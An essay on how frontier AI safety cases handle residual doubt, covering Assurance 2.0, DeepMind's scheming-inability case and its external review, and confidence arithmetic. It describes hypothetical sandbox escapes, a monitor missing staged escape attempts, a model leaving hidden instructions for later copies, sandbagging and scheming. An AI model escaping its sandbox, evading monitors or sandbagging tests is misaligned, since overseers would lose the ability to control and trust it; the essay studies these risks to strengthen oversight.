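# How much residual uncertainty a safety case should admit before a frontier AI training run

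## Safety cases and the decisions they support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore petrochemical installations write them for regulators, and since 2024 AI researchers have tried to apply the practice to frontier models, meaning models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. No safety case for a frontier model removes all doubt, so a company about to train such a model has to decide what it may leave unproven and still go ahead.

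Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the developer has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The objective is the top-level claim, the conclusion that everything else supports. An invented example shows the parts at work. A developer is halfway through the reinforcement learning stage of a new model, in which the model attempts coding and research tasks over and over and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The team wants another month. Its case might run like this:

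- Claim: continuing the run for four weeks poses no unacceptable risk that the model breaks into computers outside the company.
- Argument: to do so, the model would have to get out of its sandbox, the sealed software environment in which it works, before anyone stopped the run. The sandbox will probably hold, and if it fails, the monitoring system will alert staff in time to pause.
- Evidence: outside security testers attacked the sandbox for three weeks and did not get out. Staff planted 200 staged escape attempts, and the monitor flagged 197. In a drill, engineers halted the run within 20 minutes.
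- Scope: this computing cluster, these tools, and at most twice the computing power spent so far.

A critic could object that three of the 200 staged attempts got past the monitor. The critic could also point out that people wrote all 200, and the model may find a route that no person would have tried. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a specific reason that would make a claim false or leave it unsupported.

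In the method Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The conclusion also has to concern outcomes, so a safety case must explain why passing the standard tests makes harm sufficiently unlikely, not just report that the team ran them. As an illustration, they set the objective at a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths.

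### From nuclear plants to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that something was safe by showing that it followed the design rules for that kind of product. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own system might fail. Safety cases made the company responsible for that analysis. The practice then spread to defence, aerospace and, more recently, self-driving cars.

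Safety cases are popular, and most practitioners think them effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they prevent accidents. Critics have long said that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for the typical failure, a document written to rubber-stamp a conclusion.

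*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) was the first detailed proposal for applying safety cases to AI. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI followed in October. That year the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, also made safety cases a research programme. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included versions of the idea in their plans for more capable models.

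### What a developer can argue

Clymer and colleagues sort safety case arguments into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even unmonitored and with ample computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause one if left alone, but claims that measures such as monitoring and isolation prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do great harm, but claims that it will not because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to consider at least as credible as human experts.

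They expect developers to move through the four arguments in that order as models grow stronger. The example above is a control argument. Inability arguments come first because they are the easiest to make, but even they rest on a chain of assumptions. A red team, a group playing the attacker, lists ways in which a model or its users could cause the harm. It then designs stand-in tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, and trains the model on them. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not carry out the plans. Clymer and colleagues point out that the weak point is the red team's imagination, because the team has to be roughly as inventive as everyone who might later misuse the model.

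In 2024 AISI judged that existing models lacked the capabilities for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to address those risks. That argument has since weakened, at least for hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's then unreleased Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. A developer with such evidence can hardly argue from inability in that domain and has to argue from control or trustworthiness instead. Clymer and colleagues thought the strongest arguments from trustworthiness would probably need fundamental research advances.

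AISI meant its 2024 sketches of safety cases to show what such cases still lacked, and it warned readers for several reasons not to expect them to be "high-confidence". Every approach to measuring or limiting the risk from very capable AI depended on open scientific questions, so anyone drafting a case had to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run. Much of the evidence would be negative, such as "a red team tried to break this and failed", which is useful only with an argument that the team was capable and had reason to try hard. Researchers also disagreed widely, including on whether capable models would try to subvert their controls.

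Two years later, the first of those reasons still holds. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. He thinks such a theory is unlikely to arrive soon without the help of more powerful AI.

### Four kinds of company document

Developers publish a good deal about safety, and little of it is a safety case in the strict sense.

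| Document | What it covers | What it contains | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a company's frontier models | Rules on which capabilities require which safeguards | Standing policy, revised from time to time |
| System card | One model | Test results and a description of safeguards | Published with the model |
| Risk report | The company's models at a given date | An overall assessment of catastrophic risk | Periodically |
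| Safety case | One system in one context | An argument from evidence to a top-level claim | Before the decision it supports |

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR. The frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

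Following a framework does not show that a model is safe. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must also justify the framework itself. The framework may require nothing more for a model that falls below the threshold for help with biological weapons, but whoever writes the safety case still has to explain why a model just below that threshold is safe enough to use in the way proposed.

A system card has a different gap, because it supplies evidence but mostly leaves the reader to work out how much depends on each item. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. The company later revised that section to stress that it counts only reasoning the model writes out. Anyone relying on this figure in a safety case would have to explain what follows if some of that reasoning goes unwritten.

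### Where in a model's life the decisions fall

A go/no-go decision can come at four points. The earliest is the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies start by notifying the government of planned frontier runs. As risks grow, they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do now.

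In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers decide both whether to start a run and whether to continue it. OpenAI counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work because the model acts during them, often with tools and sometimes with a way to reach outside networks. In August 2026, it was delaying its largest planned run until smaller ones had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for safety documentation before any such run continues.

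The third point is internal use, when a company's own staff use the model, including for AI research. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The last point is external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns different safeguards to these stages: sandboxing during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have access.

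Most published arguments concern internal use and external release. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment, including internal use, and remarked only that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. Buhl and colleagues also took deployment as their main example. This is partly because most of the tests that provide the evidence need a model to run on. The law also encourages this focus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European rules in mind, covers externally deployed models and only some risks from internal use.

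Developers' commitments cover training and deployment more evenly than their safety arguments do. Of the twelve company frameworks METR reviewed, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. But developers seldom publish their reasons for deciding that a particular training run could continue.

That is unfortunate, because uncertainty is greatest for decisions about training. A company deciding whether to release a model can have testers examine the finished model for weeks. If it is deciding whether to continue reinforcement learning, it can test only the current model, which the run is meant to change. Before pre-training, it can examine only smaller or older models. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and says the results become harder to interpret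 as models grow more capable.

Feakins and colleagues would say that a developer still has something to argue from. In the industries that invented the safety case, engineers start it at the design stage and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the bird-strike test is one step among many. By that standard, AI researchers have adopted only the last step and treated it as the whole method. The criticism is fair up to a point, but the comparison is strained because engineers know a great deal about how changing a turbine blade affects how it can fail. Pachocki says AI is "grown more than designed", and if he is right, design evidence will support claims about the sandbox, the monitoring and the staff far better than claims about what the model will turn out to be.

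### Doubt, risk and uncertainty

People use "residual doubt", "residual risk" and "residual uncertainty" loosely for whatever a safety case leaves open, but the terms have different meanings. A residual doubt is an identified defeater that the developer has neither refuted nor removed. Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that remain with all safeguards in place. Residual uncertainty is everything relevant that the authors still do not know, including doubts that have not occurred to them.

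In the invented training run, the critic doubts the monitor because people wrote all the staged escape attempts. Suppose the developer responds by cutting the cluster off from the internet. This sharply reduces the risk to outside computers, but the doubt is unchanged, since nobody has shown that the monitor would catch an escape the model devised itself. Now suppose the developer instead leaves the network alone and has another AI model write a thousand new attempts, and the monitor catches every one. This removes most of the doubt and improves the developer's estimate of the danger, but the danger itself is the same because the model, the sandbox and the monitor have not changed.

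Suppose the model has learned to leave instructions for later copies of itself in files that the sandbox keeps between tasks. Nobody has thought of this, so no test covers it and the safety case doesn't list it as a doubt. If an engineer happens to discover it, uncertainty falls and the list of doubts grows, but the risk stays the same until somebody fixes the problem. A reviewer therefore cannot treat a short list of doubts as a sign of safety without knowing how hard its authors looked.

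OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. During that use, staff saw a new kind of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, then restored limited use.

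## Kinds of leftover doubt and what must be done with each

Assurance 2.0 is one of the most developed methods for deciding what a developer must do about a recorded doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical computer systems, set it out in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), with systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants in mind. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the method on frontier AI, using a template for arguing that a model cannot help hackers do serious damage.

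The method has three stages. The developer first builds a positive case, a chain of reasoning from the evidence to the top-level claim. Critics then look for defeaters, and the developer answers them. Finally, any defeaters that remain go on a list of residual doubts, and someone judges whether the list is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call their standard "indefeasible" justification. A case can meet it with doubts still open, as long as the developer is confident that none of them would change the decision.

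Bloomfield and Rushby require the smaller claims at each step to together guarantee the larger one, because if they only "strongly suggest" it, the gap may hide a safety flaw. That standard is hard to meet in an argument about a neural network. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is mainly about conventional systems and requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) warns that AI systems may lack the kind of structure and design that gives engineers reasons to believe claims about them. Assurance 2.0 is therefore better for finding what a frontier safety case lacks than for certifying one.

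### Where a doubt can sit

Bloomfield and Rushby reach their three categories by asking how a top-level claim could be false although the argument for it looks complete. Something may be missing, so that the claim could fail even with every premise true. Or nothing is missing, but a premise is false, and that premise may be either a piece of evidence or a reasoning step that does not fit the case at hand. Bloomfield and Rushby write this as an upper limit:

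P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

A deductiveness doubt is the worry that the argument is missing something. In the invented training run, the developer argued that the sandbox would probably hold and that the monitor would catch an escape in time. Both claims could be true and outside computers could still be in danger, because the model might write harmful code that an engineer copies out of the sandbox and runs elsewhere.

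An evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence. The developer should already have weighed each piece of evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby use the category mostly for small weaknesses that many pieces share. Suppose one AI model grades the transcripts of every safety test and overlooks a little of the bad behaviour each time. Every result would then be slightly wrong in the same direction.

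An interior doubt arises when a reasoning step looks valid but may not apply here. One example is the step from catching staged escape attempts to catching real ones. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, developers may sometimes let the doubt stand if the written justification for the step is merely unconvincing. If they suspect that the step is wrong, they cannot call the doubt residual and must investigate until they have eliminated it. The critic's objection to the monitor is of the second kind, so the developer could not list it under "limitations" and carry on.

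Barrett and colleagues suggest a fourth category for AI, contextual doubt, which covers outside conditions that the developer's argument depends on but the developer cannot control. In the training run, an outsider might publish a flaw in the commercial software underneath the sandbox two weeks after the team signed off the case. Barrett and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and one could class this example under deductiveness as a missing assumption. The separate category is still useful because no test before the run can settle such a doubt, so someone has to keep watching for changes during the run.

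The inequality holds only if every residual doubt has been identified, because a danger nobody thought of appears in none of its three terms.

### From objection to verdict

A defeater goes through the following steps, shown here with the critic's doubt about the monitor:

1. State it as a claim, and attach it to the part of the argument it attacks. "I don't trust the monitor" becomes "the monitor would miss escape methods that no person would think of".
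2. Investigate it, with its own small argument and its own evidence. The team might test the monitor on escape attempts written by another AI model.
3. If the defeater turns out false, refute it and keep the record, since later reviewers will probably have the same worry.
4. If it turns out true, repair the argument, the system or both. The team might cut the cluster off from the internet and rewrite the argument so that less depends on the monitor.
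5. If it is true but too small to matter, or nobody can settle it and the risk is small, record it as a residual doubt and justify doing so.

A claim counts as unsupported from the moment someone raises a defeater against it, before anyone knows whether the defeater is right, until the developer finishes resolving it. Every claim that depends on the unsupported claim also becomes unsupported, up to the top-level claim of the safety case.

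Barrett and colleagues show this with an invented case about hacking. The top-level claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the support for it is that if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and have the model offline within seven days. That figure depends on three smaller claims:

- Monitoring detects any new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days.
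- The company takes the model offline within one more day.

A critic points out that attackers work hard to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited flaws for long periods before anyone noticed. This leaves the one-day detection claim unsupported. The seven-day claim requires detection, quick revision of documents and the ability to switch the model off, so it is unsupported too, even if the evidence for the other two parts is perfect. The claim that the model poses no risk of new types of attack and the top-level claim also lose their support.

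Even if the critic proved that detection takes a month, the damage might stay small for some other reason, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat the top-level claim as unproven rather than refuted. The difference may not matter much for a go/no-go decision, since the developer bears the burden of proof.

### When a developer may live with a doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they check the logic of a case. Calling a defeater residual therefore makes all the claims it had left unsupported count as supported again, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the developer must then show, for each doubt, that the chance of having wrongly set it aside, combined with the worst that could follow, falls below a threshold for concern.

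They sort the risks by severity. A significant risk exceeds the threshold by itself, so the developer must remove or reduce it and may not call it residual. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it, so ten could be acceptable when a hundred are not. Minor risks count as manageable if the developer controls their number and total severity. Negligible risks stay below the threshold even in bulk. Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the end. The number of risks matters in a training run because a monitor may raise thousands of alerts. A tired reviewer who wrongly dismisses one has usually done little harm, but many such mistakes could together exceed the threshold.

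The safety team must also communicate its assessment outside the team. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers check whether the risk from any remaining doubt has been assessed, communicated and accepted. The acceptance has to come from a person with authority over the decision, so an engineer who writes "we accept this limitation" in an appendix has not accepted the risk on the company's behalf. Barrett and colleagues expect executives, who may have little technical background, to decide about deployment, so the safety team needs to explain the risk clearly.

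The assessment may be impossible. In the hacking example, Barrett and colleagues suppose that monitoring would eventually find a new type of attack, and that the only doubt is how quickly. The developer would then have to estimate how much harm such an attack could do before anyone noticed, and how likely that harm is. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody understands yet. Barrett and colleagues think the same problem may arise across frontier AI, and suggest that developers put more weight on resilience, the ability to absorb a harm they did not foresee. A frontier training run seems an obvious place to do this.

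### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The case covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It made a two-part inability argument that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind first argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness here means some knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled.

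DeepMind then argued that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If scheming needs both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect.

Six reviewers from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London published their assessment in April 2026. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers had less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

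The reviewers were not neutral. They included Bloomfield, who helped invent Assurance 2.0, and their lead editor was Barrett, who led the 2025 trial of the method. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counterbalance a developer's wish to find it safe. Barrett and colleagues had earlier compared the developer of a safety case to a defence lawyer and its critics to the prosecution, and the review is best read as the prosecution's side.

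Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues first read the case separately, so as not to influence one another, and wrote down their doubts. They then modelled the system, traced ways in which it could cause harm, and went through the argument claim by claim. They listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them itself, and the reviewers found none of the ten resolved. The main ones were these:

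| Claim under attack | Defeaters DeepMind had noted | Defeaters the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past oversight takes top human-level stealth | Models act faster than people, get more chances, and may have skills that human reviewers cannot follow; companies may also oversee them less closely than staff | DeepMind gave no operational evidence that the oversight works |
| Severe harm also takes situational awareness | None listed | Prompts, leaked credentials or broad tool access could supply what the model fails to work out |
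| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth | The tests may be too hard or too specific; few people took them for comparison; the model may have underperformed | The tests mainly examined the model alone, without the tools and software around it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the awareness | The tests may be too hard or too specific; the model may have underperformed | Nine of the eleven tests turn on noticing that a configuration file needs changing |

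The comparison with employees fared worst in the review. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of assertion. They also offered counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated two billion dollars or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

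The second example is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm is a billion dollars. Both examples were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument was about scheming. CrowdStrike still seriously weakens the claim, because if one bad change can get through by mistake, a model might get one through on purpose with far less than top human-level stealth.

The reviewers rated the tests somewhat higher. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at those particular tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

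### Can the case hold while its defeaters stay open?

According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future, covering immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the defeaters acceptable residual risks. They objected that DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also argued that nobody can accept residual risks while a case has unmitigated defeaters.

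DeepMind's position has some merit. Several of its defeaters matter more as models get better. A model that fails simple tests of covering its tracks will probably not fool a company's engineers next month just because it works quickly. Commercial pressure to relax oversight may also take longer than four months to have much effect.

But a short time limit does not help against every defeater. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, the danger was already there when DeepMind published. The four months also offered less protection than they seem to, because developers work to improve a model's planning and its understanding of its own situation, which make it more useful. DeepMind did not tie the limit to any measurable sign that the case had expired.

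The reviewers' rule is too blunt if taken literally. Assurance 2.0 lets a developer leave a doubt unresolved if the developer shows that the risk is small enough. The reviewers are right on the narrower point that DeepMind did not show this. Doing so may be impossible for sandbagging, since it is hard to see how anyone would put a credible figure on the risk. In that case the top-level claim stays unsupported. A company may still decide to go ahead, but it should not cite the safety case as the reason.

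The safety case lists ten ways it could be wrong, and how much they matter depends on what it was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide about deploying Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as exploratory research, although the model's documentation cites it. Listing such weaknesses is good practice in a research paper, and the reviewers praised the case as more open about its weaknesses than most public justifications. But if a decision depended on the case, any one of the ten was enough to leave its top-level claim unsupported.

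DeepMind also did not analyze how much confidence each claim needed. In the abstract, it described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm, but in the diagram of the argument it wrote that the model "could not". How sure a company needs to be depends on what could go wrong, and the case left that vague. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and the reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. They estimated that the possible harm was severe, the exposure wide and the ability to control it uncertain. Makers of cars and aircraft would face the strictest requirements for that combination. The reviewers did not rate their own confidence in DeepMind's claim, because they thought such a rating meant little while the argument had open defeaters.

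### What a useful caveat contains

A decision-maker needs to know which claim a caveat weakens, what follows if the caveat is true, and what would settle it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) draw on 46 papers for a longer list with the same core. Their 16 criteria for documenting a defeater include the part of the system it affects, its severity and likelihood, the events that should prompt a fresh look, and the risk that remains after any fix. They have tried the format on only two systems so far, so it is too early to say whether it improves decisions. The third requirement also has a precedent in Bloomfield and Rushby, who want the person judging a case to identify what evidence could disprove it.

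DeepMind told readers to take its human test scores "with a pinch of salt". A decision-maker can do almost nothing with that phrase alone. A more useful version might read: "We compared the model with only a few people. Our claim that it lacks top human-level stealth would fail if a larger group of skilled people did no better than the model. Testing fifty more people would largely settle this."

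Sandbagging and the poor human comparison are on the same list of limitations, but the poor comparison affects the stealth tests, while sandbagging would undermine all sixteen tests and with them the whole second half of the argument. The reviewers name two kinds of technique that might settle whether a model is sandbagging, drawing out hidden abilities and examining the model's internal states, and they criticise DeepMind for using neither.

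## Putting a number on confidence

After a developer has dealt with every known defeater, an executive may still ask how likely the top-level claim is to be true. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat confidence as a subjective probability, meaning how strongly an assessor believes the claim on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate it only after the argument has passed its logical checks and critics have challenged it.

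Confidence in a claim is different from a probability stated within the claim. A developer might claim that the chance of a major cyberattack is below 1% a year, and be 80% confident in that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the second kind of figure to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine come true 19 times out of 20. Nobody has a record like that for frontier safety cases, so the figure has to come from judgement and arithmetic on the parts of the argument.

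Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example for each side of the dispute over whether to use numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold.

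### How doubts combine

Suppose a top-level claim depends on ten smaller claims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that learning the truth about one reveals nothing about the others, the confidences multiply:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true, and each is 95% likely, the conclusion has only about a 60% chance of being supported. At 99% each, the chance is about 90%.

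Claims in a safety case are rarely independent, since many of them rely on the same staff, tests and assumptions. The developer can still add up the doubts. If each of ten claims has a 5% chance of being false, the doubts add up to 50%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two claims are ever false together, and 95% if a single cause would make all ten false and none can be false otherwise. The true figure can be anywhere in that range. Adding doubts is useful because it does not require independence, and Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it also does.

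A shared cause therefore reduces the overall doubt when every claim must be true, but increases it when safeguards are supposed to back each other up. In the invented training run, suppose the team is 95% confident that the sandbox will hold and 90% confident that the monitor would catch an escape in time. Either is enough to prevent harm. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. But a model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor fails whenever the sandbox does, and the chance that both fail is 5%, ten times as large.

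The same two confidences, 95% and 90%, can thus support quite different conclusions:

| How the two claims support the conclusion | Confidence if independent | Confidence guaranteed without independence |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be true | 85.5% | 85% |
| Either is enough | 99.5% | 95% |
| Each covers a separate half of the danger | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts throughout an argument. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the resulting confidence falls as the argument grows and barely reflects how its parts fit together. In their new method, the formula for each step depends on how the smaller claims support the larger one. They still consider the old formulas right for some steps, and cite the seven-day shutdown claim that Barrett and colleagues analysed as an example.

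### What a clean test record shows

Tests could supply some of the starting figures. Suppose a model attempts a task n times and never does the forbidden thing. If it fails each time with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would be a piece of luck with only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

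The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The monitor in the invented training run missed three of the 200 staged escapes, so the upper bound on its miss rate is just under 4%. If it had caught all 200, the bound would be 1.5%.

These bounds are loose for a system in heavy use. A model that performs a million tasks a day and fails once in 10,000 fails a hundred times a day. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. To show from operating history alone that a system meets that limit, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe.

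The rule also has conditions that frontier AI tends to break:

- The trials must be representative of real use, which the staged escapes, all written by people, may not be. Further training also changes the model, and the old trials then describe a different system.
- The trials must be independent. A team that produces 30,000 test prompts by rewording 30 scenarios may have learned little more than 30 trials would have taught it.
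- The model must behave the same way under test as elsewhere. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* predicts that the most capable models will increasingly realise when someone is evaluating them, which makes the tests less useful.

More trials can help with the first two problems if the team varies the trials enough. They don't help with the third, because a model that recognises every test and behaves well in it will pass whether the team runs 30 trials or 30 million.

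### Fifty simulated experts and a seven-day deadline

Barrett and colleagues tried to carry such figures through part of a hypothetical frontier safety case about hacking, which builds on a published template. They chose the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

One established way to get the starting probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they simulated 50 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and divided 40 roles among them, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. The panel went through at most five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to simulated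 experts whose answers stayed steady between rounds.

As a trial, the team gave the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and all since resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If half the events happen, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

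The team then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold:

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% |
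| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers have a limited view of how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and gets round fine-tuning | 19% |

The estimates varied by only four to seven points over ten repetitions. Barrett and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an outside reviewer could reproduce the figures. But the 50 experts are one model with different instructions, and they share its blind spots. A stronger model would probably forecast better, but its copies still wouldn't provide 50 independent opinions. Seven of the eight estimates also fall within 11 points of one another, so they help little in deciding which defeaters matter most.

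If the estimates are right, the chance that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27%, however they depend on each other, and about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent. Either figure is far too low to support the safety case. But the estimates are for an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

The panel never estimated the claims in the seven-day fragment. Barrett and colleagues simply assumed values for them: 60% for detecting the attack in time, 90% for revising the safety case and 80% for the shutdown. Each of these claims needs a side condition, for example that the shutdown drill resembled a real emergency, and a fourth condition covers the step that combines them. With assumed values for these too, the fragment has seven elements:

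0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The seven doubts add up to 150%, so unless they are assumed to be independent, the guaranteed confidence is zero. To reach 95% for the fragment by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify that much confidence in one of them, the forecast that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day. The fragment is also only a small part of the case.

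Barrett and colleagues found the figures more useful for comparing possible fixes. Critics had objected that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, and that executives under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol. If refuting the first objection raised confidence in detection from 60% to 85%, confidence in the fragment would rise from 17% to 25%. If refuting the second raised confidence in the shutdown from 80% to 90%, confidence in the fragment would rise only to 20%. These inputs are also invented, but a team can vary them to see whether the order of priorities changes.

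They concluded that credible numbers are very hard to get but that trying to get them improves the safety case, partly because the method makes developers write down conditions they would otherwise leave unstated. For instance, the seven-day claim follows from its three parts only if no time passes between steps. However, each condition the developer adds lowers the total if there is any doubt about it, so a thorough case can score worse than a sloppy one.

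Barrett and colleagues suggest that future work could avoid this problem by moving the probability into the top-level claim. The developer would claim that the chance of damage above a given sum is at most a given percentage, instead of claiming that the model poses no unacceptable risk and attaching a confidence to that claim. The argument would then have to justify the percentage with reasoning specific to the system, which a general formula applied from outside cannot provide.

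### Whether the formulas can be trusted

Safety engineers were sceptical of such calculations long before anyone applied them to frontier AI. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The techniques' inventors had mostly supported them with worked examples that gave plausible answers. Graydon and Holloway varied those examples and found implausible answers for nine of the twelve techniques. They had no worked example for two of the others, and the example for the last was unsuitable.

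Some of the formulas let good evidence in one place hide missing or unfavourable evidence in another. A simple average shows the problem. If a team is 99% confident that it has controlled each of 19 hazards and has no evidence about the twentieth, the average is 94%. In other counterexamples, the result depended on how engineers divided up the hazards. If the same team splits each of its 19 well-controlled hazards in two, the average rises to 96%, although the system is no safer.

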